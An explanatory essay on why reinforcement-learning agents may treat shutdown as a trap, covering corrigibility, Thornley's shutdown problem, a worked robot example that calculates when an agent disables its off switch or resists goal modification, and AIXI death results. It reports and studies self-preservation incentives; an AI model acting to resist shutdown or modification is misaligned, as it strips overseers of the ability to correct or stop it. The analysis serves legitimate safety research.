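# Shutdown as an absorbing state: why agents that avoid traps may resist being switched off

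## What is a trap, and why might shutdown be one?

In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents learning from reward, a trap is a state that permanently lowers the reward an agent can still obtain once it enters. A rover that drives off a cliff has entered a trap, because nothing it does afterwards can recover the reward it lost. A learning agent has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know, so researchers have long looked for ways to let it learn without entering a trap.

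A separate body of work covers how to build an agent that lets its operators switch it off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes "safe learning", in which the agent makes no fatal mistake while it learns, from "corrigibility", in which the agent cooperates when people try to repair a flaw in its design. Shutdown involves both. When operators shut an agent down for good, its reward stops and no action of its own can bring it back. By the agent's own measure, this may be no different from falling off a cliff, so an agent that has learned to avoid cliffs may also have a reason to avoid the operators who can shut it down.

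### States, rewards and value

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard model in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent observes a state $S_t$, meaning the situation it is in, and picks an action $A_t$. The environment answers with a new state and a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$. A table of probabilities describes how the environment works:

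$$p(s', r \mid s, a)$$

This is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$. It depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the next state and reward. The agent acts according to its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$.

The rewards define the goal. A robot that should collect empty cans might earn 1 for each can, and a robot in a maze might lose 1 for every step before it gets out, which makes the fastest route the best one. What counts is the whole stream of rewards, and a stream without end can add up to infinity. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. A reward of 1 in every step for ever then has a finite sum:

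$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

That is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more the distant future counts.

The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; S_t = s\right]$$

Write $V^*(s)$ for the value under the best possible policy. An agent that does not know the table $p$ at the outset will usually fall short of $V^*$, and regret is the size of the shortfall, counted from the starting state $s_0$:

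$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0)$$

An agent can't avoid some regret, because learning takes time. Theorists therefore study how regret grows as the agent plans further ahead, over a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If regret grows more slowly than the horizon ("sublinear" regret), the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and we can fairly say the agent has learned its environment. If regret grows in proportion to the horizon, the agent keeps losing at the same rate for ever.

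### Absorbing states and traps

An absorbing state is one that the agent never leaves, whatever it does. The definition depends only on the dynamics, not on reward. Sutton and Barto use absorbing states for harmless bookkeeping. They model the end of a game as a state that leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0 from then on. In their golf example, each stroke gives a reward of −1, and the absorbing state is the ball in the hole. That state has a value of 0 and every other position has a negative value, so the best policy gets the ball into the hole in as few strokes as possible.

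Whether a state is a trap depends on the rewards as well. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if reaching it forces regret to grow linearly, and gives a test for the actions that avoid one. First multiply every value by $1-\gamma$, so that with rewards between 0 and 1 the values also lie between 0 and 1. Then let $\gamma$ approach 1. A slip that costs one unit of reward once costs only about $1-\gamma$ on this scale, which vanishes in the limit. A slip that costs one unit in every later step costs about $(1-\gamma) \cdot \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 1$, and that does not vanish. With $Q(s,a,\gamma)$ for the best rescaled value still available after action $a$ in state $s$, the actions that keep out of traps are

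$$\mathcal{A}^0(s) = \arg\max_a \; \lim_{\gamma \to 1} Q(s, a, \gamma)$$

Being absorbing is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a trap. The golf hole is absorbing but is not a trap. A delivery robot that has rolled into a basement with many rooms and no ramp can still move between the rooms, so no single room is absorbing, but the robot is trapped because it will never deliver anything again. Not every author makes this distinction. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a trap as a set of states from which the agent cannot reach the others, which would include the golf hole. The distinction matters for the off switch because a permanent shutdown is absorbing by construction, so whether it is also a trap depends on what the agent could have earned by staying on.

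Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that whether an agent avoids death can depend on the range of its rewards. They study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable environment, and a related agent that knows its true environment from the start. In these models the probabilities of the next observation may add up to less than 1, and they interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to an absorbing death state with reward 0. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, and the agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some alternative has positive value. If rewards instead lie between −1 and 0, death is the best outcome, and when every reward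 is negative, this agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every state except death can change whether an agent avoids death or seeks it. If death's reward shifted too, the value of every state would change by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and the agent's preferences would stay the same, but death's reward is fixed at 0. Suppose that work gives a reward of 0.5 per step, so the agent prefers working to death. Subtracting 1 from the reward for work lowers it to −0.5 per step, and the agent now prefers death. Death has changed from a trap into a goal, although the environment's dynamics are the same. Martin and colleagues caution that their agents are incomputable and that real ones may behave differently, but this arithmetic doesn't depend on incomputability and applies to any agent whose reward stops at shutdown.

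### An example with no safe first move

Kosoy uses two small environments to show that no algorithm, however careful, can always find out where the traps are without entering one. In the first, the agent starts in state $s_1$ and earns 1 for as long as it takes action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, it moves to state $s_2$ and earns 0 forever. The second environment is the same except that $a$ and $b$ are swapped.

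Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which of the two environments it is in. Suppose its algorithm picks $a$ with probability $q$. It then falls into the trap on the first move with probability $1-q$ in the first environment and $q$ in the second. At least one of these probabilities is $1/2$ or more, so in at least one of the environments the algorithm loses an expected reward of about $T/2$ or more over $T$ steps, which is linear regret. The first move reveals which environment the agent is in, but an agent that has fallen into the trap can no longer use that knowledge.

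Adding a third action that does nothing and gives a reward of, say, 0.1 would not help either. An agent that always took it would never fall, but would still lose 0.9 per step against the best policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker version, called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action brings high reward for ever and the other low reward for ever. An untried action could lead to either outcome, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk taking it.

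The agent lacks prior knowledge, and no algorithm can produce that knowledge on its own. Kosoy observes that people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can do. The difficulty is getting it to the agent, either through a formal specification or by keeping a human in the loop. Kosoy's own algorithm uses the second method, letting the agent pass doubtful decisions to an advisor.

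### Two ways of assuming traps away

Most of the theory avoids the problem. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most learning algorithms with a proven bound on regret assume the agent can recover from every mistake, and essentially work by trying everything.

One form of the no-traps assumption is that the environment is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with a suitable policy. In such an environment, a mistake only delays the agent. Cohen and colleagues discuss the closely related assumption of ergodicity and consider it a worse idealisation than the ones engineers usually make. An algorithm designed for a textbook kind of random noise tends to do slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for a world without traps can fail completely in a world that has them, because it will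 enter them while exploring.

The other form is to learn in episodes, with the environment returning to its starting state after each attempt. Video games work like this, and *Trial without Error* (2017) notes that researchers do not mind if an Atari-playing agent dies millions of times while learning a game. Some theorists keep the episodes but drop the reset. They divide one long run into intervals and compare the agent in each interval with a policy that acts optimally during that interval but starts from the situation the agent's earlier actions created. Kosoy objects that this measure ignores the harm that earlier mistakes do in later intervals. If an agent enters a trap in the third interval, it is compared in the fourth with the best policy from inside the trap, where all actions are equally worthless, so it scores perfectly. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to do well on this measure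 across a wide enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Neither assumption holds for a deployed agent that its operators can switch off permanently. Once it is off, no action can return it to operation, so the environment is not communicating. The task does not reset either, because no new attempt begins. Training in a simulator beforehand helps only to the extent that the simulator matches the environment where the agent is deployed, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will always meet situations that nobody prepared it for.

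Whether a shutdown is a trap depends largely on whether it is permanent. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot can run its battery flat while searching. It then shuts down, waits for someone to rescue it, receives a reward of −3 and continues with a full charge, so the shutdown is only a temporary setback. If nobody came to rescue the robot, the same shutdown would be absorbing. Whether a shutdown is permanent therefore depends partly on what people do afterwards, but the agent's choices depend on whether its model of the world includes a restart.

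### The shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks what it would take to build an agent for which none of this leads to conflict. As Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, states it, the task is to design artificial agents that

1. shut down when someone presses the shutdown button,
2. do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

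The third condition is needed because a machine that does nothing easily meets the first two, and developers who had to choose between a safe but useless agent and a useful one might well choose the useful one. Thornley contrasts MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, with a more capable robot. MuZero has no information about the people who could turn it off and cannot stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on them. The robot might be able to disable its own off switch, so whether it shuts down also depends on its goal. Thornley then proves three theorems about when such agents interfere with the shutdown button.

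Both the problem and the word "corrigible" go back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford. Under the paper's definition, a corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It also does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

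Soares and colleagues expect ordinary agents to fail this standard by default. An agent can achieve more of almost any goal by continuing to run, so it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. The same reasoning applies when operators leave the system running but replace its goal. The agent judges that change by its current goal, which a future spent on something else would usually serve poorly. The argument doesn't assume that the agent has a survival instinct or that its reward function mentions one. It implies that the off state is a trap under almost any reward function. The exceptions include golf and the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues, where an agent would rather stop than continue, and condition 2 forbids acting on that preference too.

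### A robot with an off switch

A small decision problem makes the conflict concrete. It is an invention for the purpose of illustration and comes from none of the works above. A robot starts in a working state, with a discount factor of 0.9, and its operators have an off switch. In each step at work it can choose among these actions:

| Action | Reward in that step | What follows |
|---|---|---|
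| Carry on | 1 | Work again with probability 0.95; with probability 0.05 the operators switch the robot off |
| Disable the off switch | 0 | Reward 1 per step for ever, with no further risk of shutdown |
| Switch itself off | 0 | The off state |

There is also an unmarked shortcut. It may lead to a pit, and before taking it, the robot can't tell from its observations whether it does.

The off state and the pit are both absorbing, since the robot is never restarted from one or rescued from the other, and both give a reward of 0 at every step. The model contains only states, probabilities and rewards, so the two states are equivalent in the model. The operators see a large difference, because a robot in the pit is broken, while a robot in the off state is one they decided to stop, perhaps because they had noticed something wrong with its goal. They would like the robot to avoid the pit and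 leave the off switch alone, but the rewards so far don't distinguish between the two states.

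## When does an agent lose by being switched off or modified?

An agent loses by being switched off when the off state is worth less to it than continuing. Whether it also has a reason to prevent shutdown depends on how much reward it would give up to do so. In the robot example, the table of rewards determines both amounts.

Let $V$ be the value of carrying on in every step. The robot earns 1 now, then works again with probability 0.95 or enters the off state, worth 0, with probability 0.05:

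$$V = 1 + 0.9\,(0.95\,V + 0.05 \cdot 0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{1}{1-0.855} \approx 6.90$$

If the robot disables the off switch, it earns 0 in the first step and 1 in every later step. An endless stream of 1s is worth 10, and the one-step delay reduces this to 0.9 × 10 = 9. Switching itself off is worth 0. A robot that maximises value therefore disables the switch immediately, because working for one more step first would reduce the total to 1 + 0.855 × 9 ≈ 8.70.

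The robot gives up one unit of reward to remove a 5% risk, in each step, of losing all later reward. If the risk were small enough, it wouldn't be worth the price. For a shutdown probability $p$ per step, disabling pays only if

$$p > \left(\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

which is about 1.2% when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about 0.01% when $\gamma$ is 0.99. A more far-sighted robot has more to lose, so a much smaller risk of shutdown gives it a reason to act. The preference for staying on isn't peculiar to this robot's rewards either, as the theorems on survival and power-seeking reviewed in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggest.

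### How much the off state would have to be worth

Suppose the off state gave a reward of $r$ per step instead of 0. Entering it would then be worth $10r$, and the value of carrying on would be

$$V = \frac{1 + 0.45\,r}{0.145}$$

This exceeds 9 when $r$ is above about 0.68, and the robot then no longer gains by disabling the switch. When $r$ exceeds about 1.17, the robot does better by switching itself off, which is worth $9r$.

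| Reward per step in the off state | Carry on | Disable the off switch | Switch itself off | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.90 | 9 | 0 | Disable |
| 0.5 | 8.45 | 9 | 4.5 | Disable |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Carry on |
| 1.3 | 10.93 | 9 | 11.7 | Switch itself off |

The robot works and leaves the switch alone when the value of shutdown is between 0.68 and 1.17. Designs that deliberately set this value must keep it within a similar range.

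The same formula covers modification. Suppose the operators still intervene with probability 0.05 per step, but now they replace the robot's goal and leave the robot running. Then $r$ is the reward that the modified robot would earn by the old goal. The robot tolerates a modification that preserves at least about 68% of its present reward rate. If the robot delivers parcels and the operators want it to drive more carefully, it has no reason to object, even if that reduces its deliveries by a fifth. If they want it to clean floors and deliver nothing, modification is as bad for it as the pit, however useful clean floors are to the operators.

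The 68% threshold comes from the numbers in the example. The general formula is $\gamma - (1-\gamma)^2/(\gamma p)$, which rises to about 99% with a discount factor of 0.99. A robot that far-sighted would resist almost any change of goal that reduced its reward as measured by its old goal.

### Which goal does the agent use to judge a modification?

The threshold assumes that the robot judges its successor by its own current goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares this assumption with two alternatives. The agents in the paper can rewrite their own policy or their utility function, which scores how well things are going.

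A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by whatever utility function it will have at that step, so its best option is to give itself a function that always returns the maximum score. A hedonistic robot would welcome operators who made this change, since its successor would score 1 per step under the new function. But the successor would score 1 only while running, so it would still have the original motive to disable the off switch, and it would no longer care about parcels. Everitt and colleagues describe this outcome as a survival agent, which might be hard to stop, though they also allow for milder outcomes in which the agent doesn't care whether it runs.

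An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but predicts its future as if its present policy would always choose its actions, even if it is modified. An ignorant robot would value carrying on at 10, as if the operators never intervened, and would leave the switch alone. It would also be indifferent to damaging its own program, because it doesn't foresee how the damage would change its actions.

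A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts which policy will be in charge later. The robot with the 68% threshold is of this type. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it changes itself into will also act optimally by the original utility function, on the course of events that actually occurs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that change themselves only when they strictly gain by it, and the later proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

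This protects the agent's goal from drifting, even if the goal was badly chosen. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers specified the utility function wrongly and want to change it, the agent will resist. Their theorem doesn't directly establish this, since it concerns changes the agent makes to itself, but Soares and colleagues also expect ordinary agents to resist such changes. Ignorant agents may damage themselves by accident and hedonistic agents may deliberately abandon their task, so neither is a safe alternative.

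### What a restart changes

So far the off state has been permanent. Suppose instead that the operators restart a switched-off robot with probability 0.5 in each step, with its goal intact. Let $U$ be the value of being off:

$$U = 0.9\,(0.5\,V + 0.5\,U), \qquad \text{so} \qquad U \approx 0.82\,V$$

Substituting this into the equation for carrying on gives

$$V = 1 + 0.9\,(0.95\,V + 0.05\,U) \approx 9.24$$

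This is more than the 9 that disabling is worth, so the robot no longer has a motive to prevent shutdown. The break-even restart probability is about 0.34 per step, or an average wait of about three steps. Shutdown still reduces the robot's expected reward, but by less than the one unit it would give up to prevent it.

Operators often switch a machine off to change it. Suppose they restart the robot with probability 0.5 per step, give it a new goal, and never interrupt it again. The robot then tolerates shutdown only if its successor keeps at least about 83% of the old reward rate. This threshold is higher than the 68% for a modification without a pause because the robot also loses reward while it is off.

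Restarts also show that whether an act is irreversible depends on whose options one counts. Once the robot is off, it cannot turn itself back on, but after disabling the switch it can still do everything it could do before. The operators can restart a robot that is off, or leave it off, but they may have no way to stop one whose switch no longer works. A robot instructed to avoid irreversible acts would therefore prevent shutdown if it counted its own options, and leave the switch alone if it counted the operators' options.

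The operators can only undo a shutdown if they have prepared for it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between users and their AI agents, makes the general point that people can undo an operation only if its design preserves what the reversal needs. For a computer program, that includes a saved copy. The AI developer Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly. The pledge, quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, holds for at least the lifetime of the company. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

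A saved copy does little to reduce the agent's loss if the operators are unlikely to run it. If nobody ever does, the restart probability is 0, and a reward maximiser like the robot has as much reason to disable the switch as it would without the copy. *On model weight preservation* argues that if a company has to shut down a severely dangerous system, keeping its weights may be reckless, because outsiders could steal them or the system itself could copy them elsewhere. A commenter on the post replies that the company could keep such weights offline and isolated, as laboratories isolate smallpox samples. Whether the company deletes the weights or isolates them, it is unlikely to allow a restart, so the conflict remains.

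### Death as missing probability

The robot's designers wrote the off state into its model. Martin and colleagues show that an equivalent state can arise without anyone specifying it, from the way AIXI, the idealised agent they study, predicts what will happen next.

Some of the programs that AIXI uses to model its environment stop producing output after a while. No algorithm can pick all of them out in advance, since that would amount to solving the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever stops. AIXI therefore has to keep them among its hypotheses, which is why the probabilities of its next percept, meaning its next observation and reward, can fall short of 1. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, the shortfall in an environment $\mu$ is

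$$L_\mu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid h, a)$$

where the sum runs over all possible percepts $e$. Martin and colleagues treat this shortfall as the chance of death because the agent's policy turns a history ending in a percept into an action. If no percept arrives, the policy has no input and the agent never acts again.

The proof that a shortfall in probability is equivalent to entering an absorbing state uses a second environment with one extra percept, the death percept. This percept has a reward of 0 and recurs forever once it has occurred. Its probability is exactly the shortfall, so the probabilities now add up to 1. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the added terms are all probabilities multiplied by a reward of 0. An agent with missing probability therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although nothing in its program assigns a reward to death.

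The results on avoiding and seeking death apply only when death is certain and immediate, because they compare the other actions with a death worth exactly 0. Even an agent with positive rewards may accept a risk of death for a high enough reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction has a 1/2 probability of ending before the reward arrives. Each step of delay halves a reward's value. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the perilous one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the probability of ending were below 1/3, the perilous action would be worth more.

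### Why adding a constant matters

The standard theory of reward shaping explains why adding a constant to every reward except death's can change what an agent does. Shaping means giving an agent extra rewards to speed up its learning. A theorem by Ng and colleagues from 1999, restated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), guarantees that the best policies stay the same if the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ has the form

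$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Over a run, these extra rewards cancel except for one term at the start and one at the end. In a task that ends, the term at the end must not depend on the agent's actions, and designers can ensure this by setting $\Phi$ to 0 in every absorbing state. A constant $c$ per step corresponds to $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in all states. If the constant stops at shutdown, the term at the end depends on when shutdown comes, and the agent can influence that.

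In the robot example, adding $c$ to every reward outside the off state has the same effect on the robot's choices as giving the off state a reward of $-c$, so the table of values above applies here too. If the designers subtract 0.5 from these rewards, the robot still disables the switch. If they subtract 1, it carries on working, and if they subtract 1.3, it switches itself off.

Designers can accidentally make this mistake with ordinary computable agents. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found it in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. In the methods they examined, a second program, the discriminator, estimates how closely each action resembles the expert's. It gives this estimate as a number $D$ between 0 and 1, which a formula turns into a reward. The absorbing state at the end of the task gets a reward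 of 0 by default. With the formula $-\log(1-D)$, rewards are never negative, so the agent gains by delaying the end. With $\log D$, rewards are never positive, so the agent gains by ending early, even in tasks where the expert was trying to keep going.

Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An imitator could instead return to the first state once before finishing. With an optimal discriminator, the step to the second state earns about 0.3, the step back earns about 0 and the last step earns about 0.48. At a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route is worth about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the imitator learns to take the detour. Kostrikov and colleagues propose also learning the absorbing state's reward from the demonstrations instead of leaving it at 0. *Analyzing and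 Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) similarly recommends tuning the value of the final state, setting it lower when rewards are positive and higher when they are negative.

A system that learns its reward from human preferences can have the same problem, because preferences may leave the constant undetermined. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies a case in which adding a constant to the learned function doesn't change how well it fits the preference data. If the system then uses that function as a reward in tasks of varying length, a constant that nobody chose can determine whether ending the task is desirable. One solution is to add an absorbing state with a reward of 0 to the training data.

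Even an agent whose assigned goal is to shut down may stay on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that a human wants to shut down, but which confuses the reward for reaching a goal with the value of getting closer to it. Because the agent is rewarded for each step towards shutdown, it may get more reward by continuing to take such steps than by shutting down.

Martin and colleagues suggest using the dependence on rewards as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a motive to destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. This motive would act as a "tripwire" against an agent that kept improving itself, and designers would not have to specify a condition that a clever agent could evade. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that it would be hard to give it a relatively safe way to end its own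 operation.

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, object that such an agent, though fairly safe, isn't very useful, because it shuts down instead of doing its tasks. For example, with 1.3 subtracted from its rewards, the robot switches itself off in the first step and never delivers a parcel. It also breaks Thornley's condition that an agent should not try to get its own button pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that condition, arguing that an agent may rightly encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

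Gunter and colleagues also ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment would still do so in a slightly different one. They represent shutdown as a set of states that the agent can't leave. Suppose every policy whose value is within some margin of the best reaches such a state in fewer than $N$ steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, policies within half that margin take fewer than $N+1$ steps on average, provided they don't "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and the guarantee then fails. A designer who relies on an agent's motive to shut down therefore has to make sure that the agent can't leave the state it enters.

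### What a survivor learns about its own risk

AIXI doesn't know its environment in advance, so it has to use experience to estimate its chance of dying. It only gains experience while it is alive, and this biases what it can learn.

Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two models of the world. In one, each step carries a 10% risk of death, and in the other there is no risk. The safe model predicts survival with certainty, and the risky one predicts it with probability 0.9. After 20 survivals, the agent's belief in the risky model is

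$$\frac{0.9^{20}}{0.9^{20} + 1} \approx 0.11$$

and its estimate of the risk in the next step has fallen from 5% to about 1.1%. No observation can push its belief the other way, because the only event that would favour the risky model is the agent's own death.

Martin and colleagues prove this in general. For any risky environment, they construct a safe twin by rescaling the percept probabilities to add up to 1. If the agent considers both possible, its belief in the true, risky environment relative to the safe twin never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a risky step. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes tends to 0. This is correct in a safe environment, but AIXI reaches the same estimate in a computable environment that is risky.

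The agent reasons correctly. If half of a large group of such agents started in each world, about 11% of those alive after 20 steps would be in the risky one, which matches the agents' own estimate. But every survivor in the risky world would be 89% confident that it was in the safe one. Only about 12% of the agents that started there would live long enough to be this mistaken, and with a constant risk of 10% per step, almost none would live long enough to approach the certainty that the theorem describes.

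This kind of learning can remove the robot's motive to disable its switch. Suppose the robot starts by giving equal probability to a 5% shutdown risk per step and to no risk. Carrying on is then worth the average of 6.90 and 10, about 8.45, so it disables the switch at once. If instead it can't reach the switch for the first 15 steps and nobody shuts it down in that time, the probability it gives to the 5% risk falls to about 32%. Carrying on is now worth about 9.02, so the robot leaves the switch alone, even though its operators may be just as ready to use it as they were at the start.

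An agent's survival is evidence only about the actions it has taken. Martin and colleagues imagine an environment in which one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it observes exactly what it would in an otherwise identical environment where jumping is safe. Its relative belief in the two environments therefore never changes, and it may go on believing that the jump would kill it. An agent can thus be sure that it will live forever, given the actions it will choose, without being sure that it would survive any action. Similarly, a robot that has never entered a certain room learns nothing from surviving elsewhere about whether its operators would switch it off for entering.

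### Does missing probability have to mean death?

Wyeth and Hutter dispute the interpretation these results rest on, although Hutter co-wrote the earlier paper. They know of no strong argument that AIXI's missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. A hypothesis may stop making predictions even though the world continues. On this view, the missing probability represents ignorance, and the agent should consider every way of distributing it over possible futures. They study a cautious rule that values each policy by the worst of these distributions.

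When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst future after the predictions stop is a reward of 0 for ever. The cautious rule then gives the same values as treating the missing probability as death, so the agent avoids missing probability on either interpretation. With rewards between −1 and 0, the two interpretations give different values, because death still has a value of 0, the best possible, while the worst future is a reward of −1 for ever. An agent that followed the cautious rule would therefore not seek out missing probability. Adding a constant to all its rewards wouldn't change its behaviour, because the value of the worst future would shift with all the others.

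The choice of interpretation can also change how an agent behaves when rewards are positive. The perilous environment contains only rewards of 1 and 2, so an agent following the cautious rule assumes the worst case, a reward of 1 forever, once the predictions end. Always taking the perilous action is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, and the agent prefers it to the safe action. If the missing probability really meant death, this agent would run a 50% risk of dying at every step. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that their alternative is correct, and they note that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. The dispute makes no difference for an explicit off state like the robot's, because the designers have specified what follows shutdown and what reward it brings.

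AIXI also can't represent modification, because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI can predict that its percepts will stop, but not that someone will replace its goal while the percepts continue. The results of Martin and colleagues therefore apply to shutdown but not to modification.

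An earlier model, in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), does not have this restriction. Its agents are patterned on AIXI, and their code is part of the environment, which can read and rewrite it. The agents can also alter their own inputs. Ring and Orseau find that, under what they call reasonable circumstances, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. They define survival as keeping its code intact, so this agent has the same reason to resist operators who would rewrite it as those who would erase it.

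## How do exploration methods treat the off switch?

In most of the calculations so far, the robot knew what each action would lead to. A learning agent has to find this out by trying actions, and how it chooses which ones to try can determine whether it disables the off switch. If it explores thoroughly enough, it may disable the switch even when doing so earns no reward. An agent that only visits states it can return from may also disable the switch, because shutdown would prevent its return.

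### Acting optimally in the end

A very general standard for a learning agent is that it should eventually act as well as possible, whatever environment it is in. Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions of this standard, and Cohen and colleagues use both. Let $h_{<t}$ stand for everything the agent did and observed before step $t$, and rescale values to lie between 0 and 1. An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\nu$ whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

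$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to 0. Suppose one lever pays out two times in three and another one time in three. The strong version requires the probability of pulling the better lever to tend to 1. The weak version only requires this of the lever's share of all pulls, so the agent may keep going back to the worse lever as long as it does so ever more rarely.

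Both values in the formula start from the agent's present history, so an agent that is already in a trap meets the standard easily. Kosoy and Plaut et al. criticise other guarantees for the same flaw. Sublinear regret, which is measured from the beginning, is much harder to achieve.

The standard is also strict because an agent must meet it in every computable environment. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents the first agent known to meet the strong version, called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq usually takes the action that looks best by its current beliefs. At other times it follows an "expedition", the plan of $m$ steps from which it expects to learn most about its environment. At each step, it follows a given $m$-step expedition with a probability equal to the smaller of $1/(m^2(m+1))$ and a constant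 times the expected gain in information. Inq starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount, and its probability of exploring tends to 0.

An agent may keep exploring forever even if its probability of exploring tends to 0. For example, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores less and less often, but it never stops for good because these probabilities add up to infinity.

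### The Try Everything Lemma

Cohen and colleagues prove that exploring this thoroughly is dangerous. Their proof relies on the No Heaven Assumption that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment, meaning that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. The agent may still earn the maximal reward now and then, even infinitely often.

Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The proof for a single action $x$ in a situation $C$ goes as follows.

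1. Suppose the agent tries $x$ in $C$ exactly $n$ times and then never again, although $C$ keeps recurring.
2. Imagine another environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has tried $x$ in $C$ one more time. After that, every reward is 1.
3. The agent never makes that extra attempt, so its experience has the same probabilities in both environments, and it behaves in the same way in both.
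4. In the imagined environment, trying $x$ once more would be worth 1 each time $C$ recurs. The agent's actual value stays below 1 by some fixed margin, because of the No Heaven Assumption.
5. The gap between the best value and the agent's value therefore doesn't shrink to 0 in the imagined environment. Since that environment is computable, the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the starting point.

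Induction on the number of steps extends the argument to longer courses of action. The imagined environment can be absurdly unlikely, because the standard gives no weight to likelihood. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

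The theorem about destruction follows quickly. Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation recurs forever and some course of $k$ steps from there would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent takes that course infinitely often. After $n$ separate attempts, the probability that the event hasn't happened is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to 0. So with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

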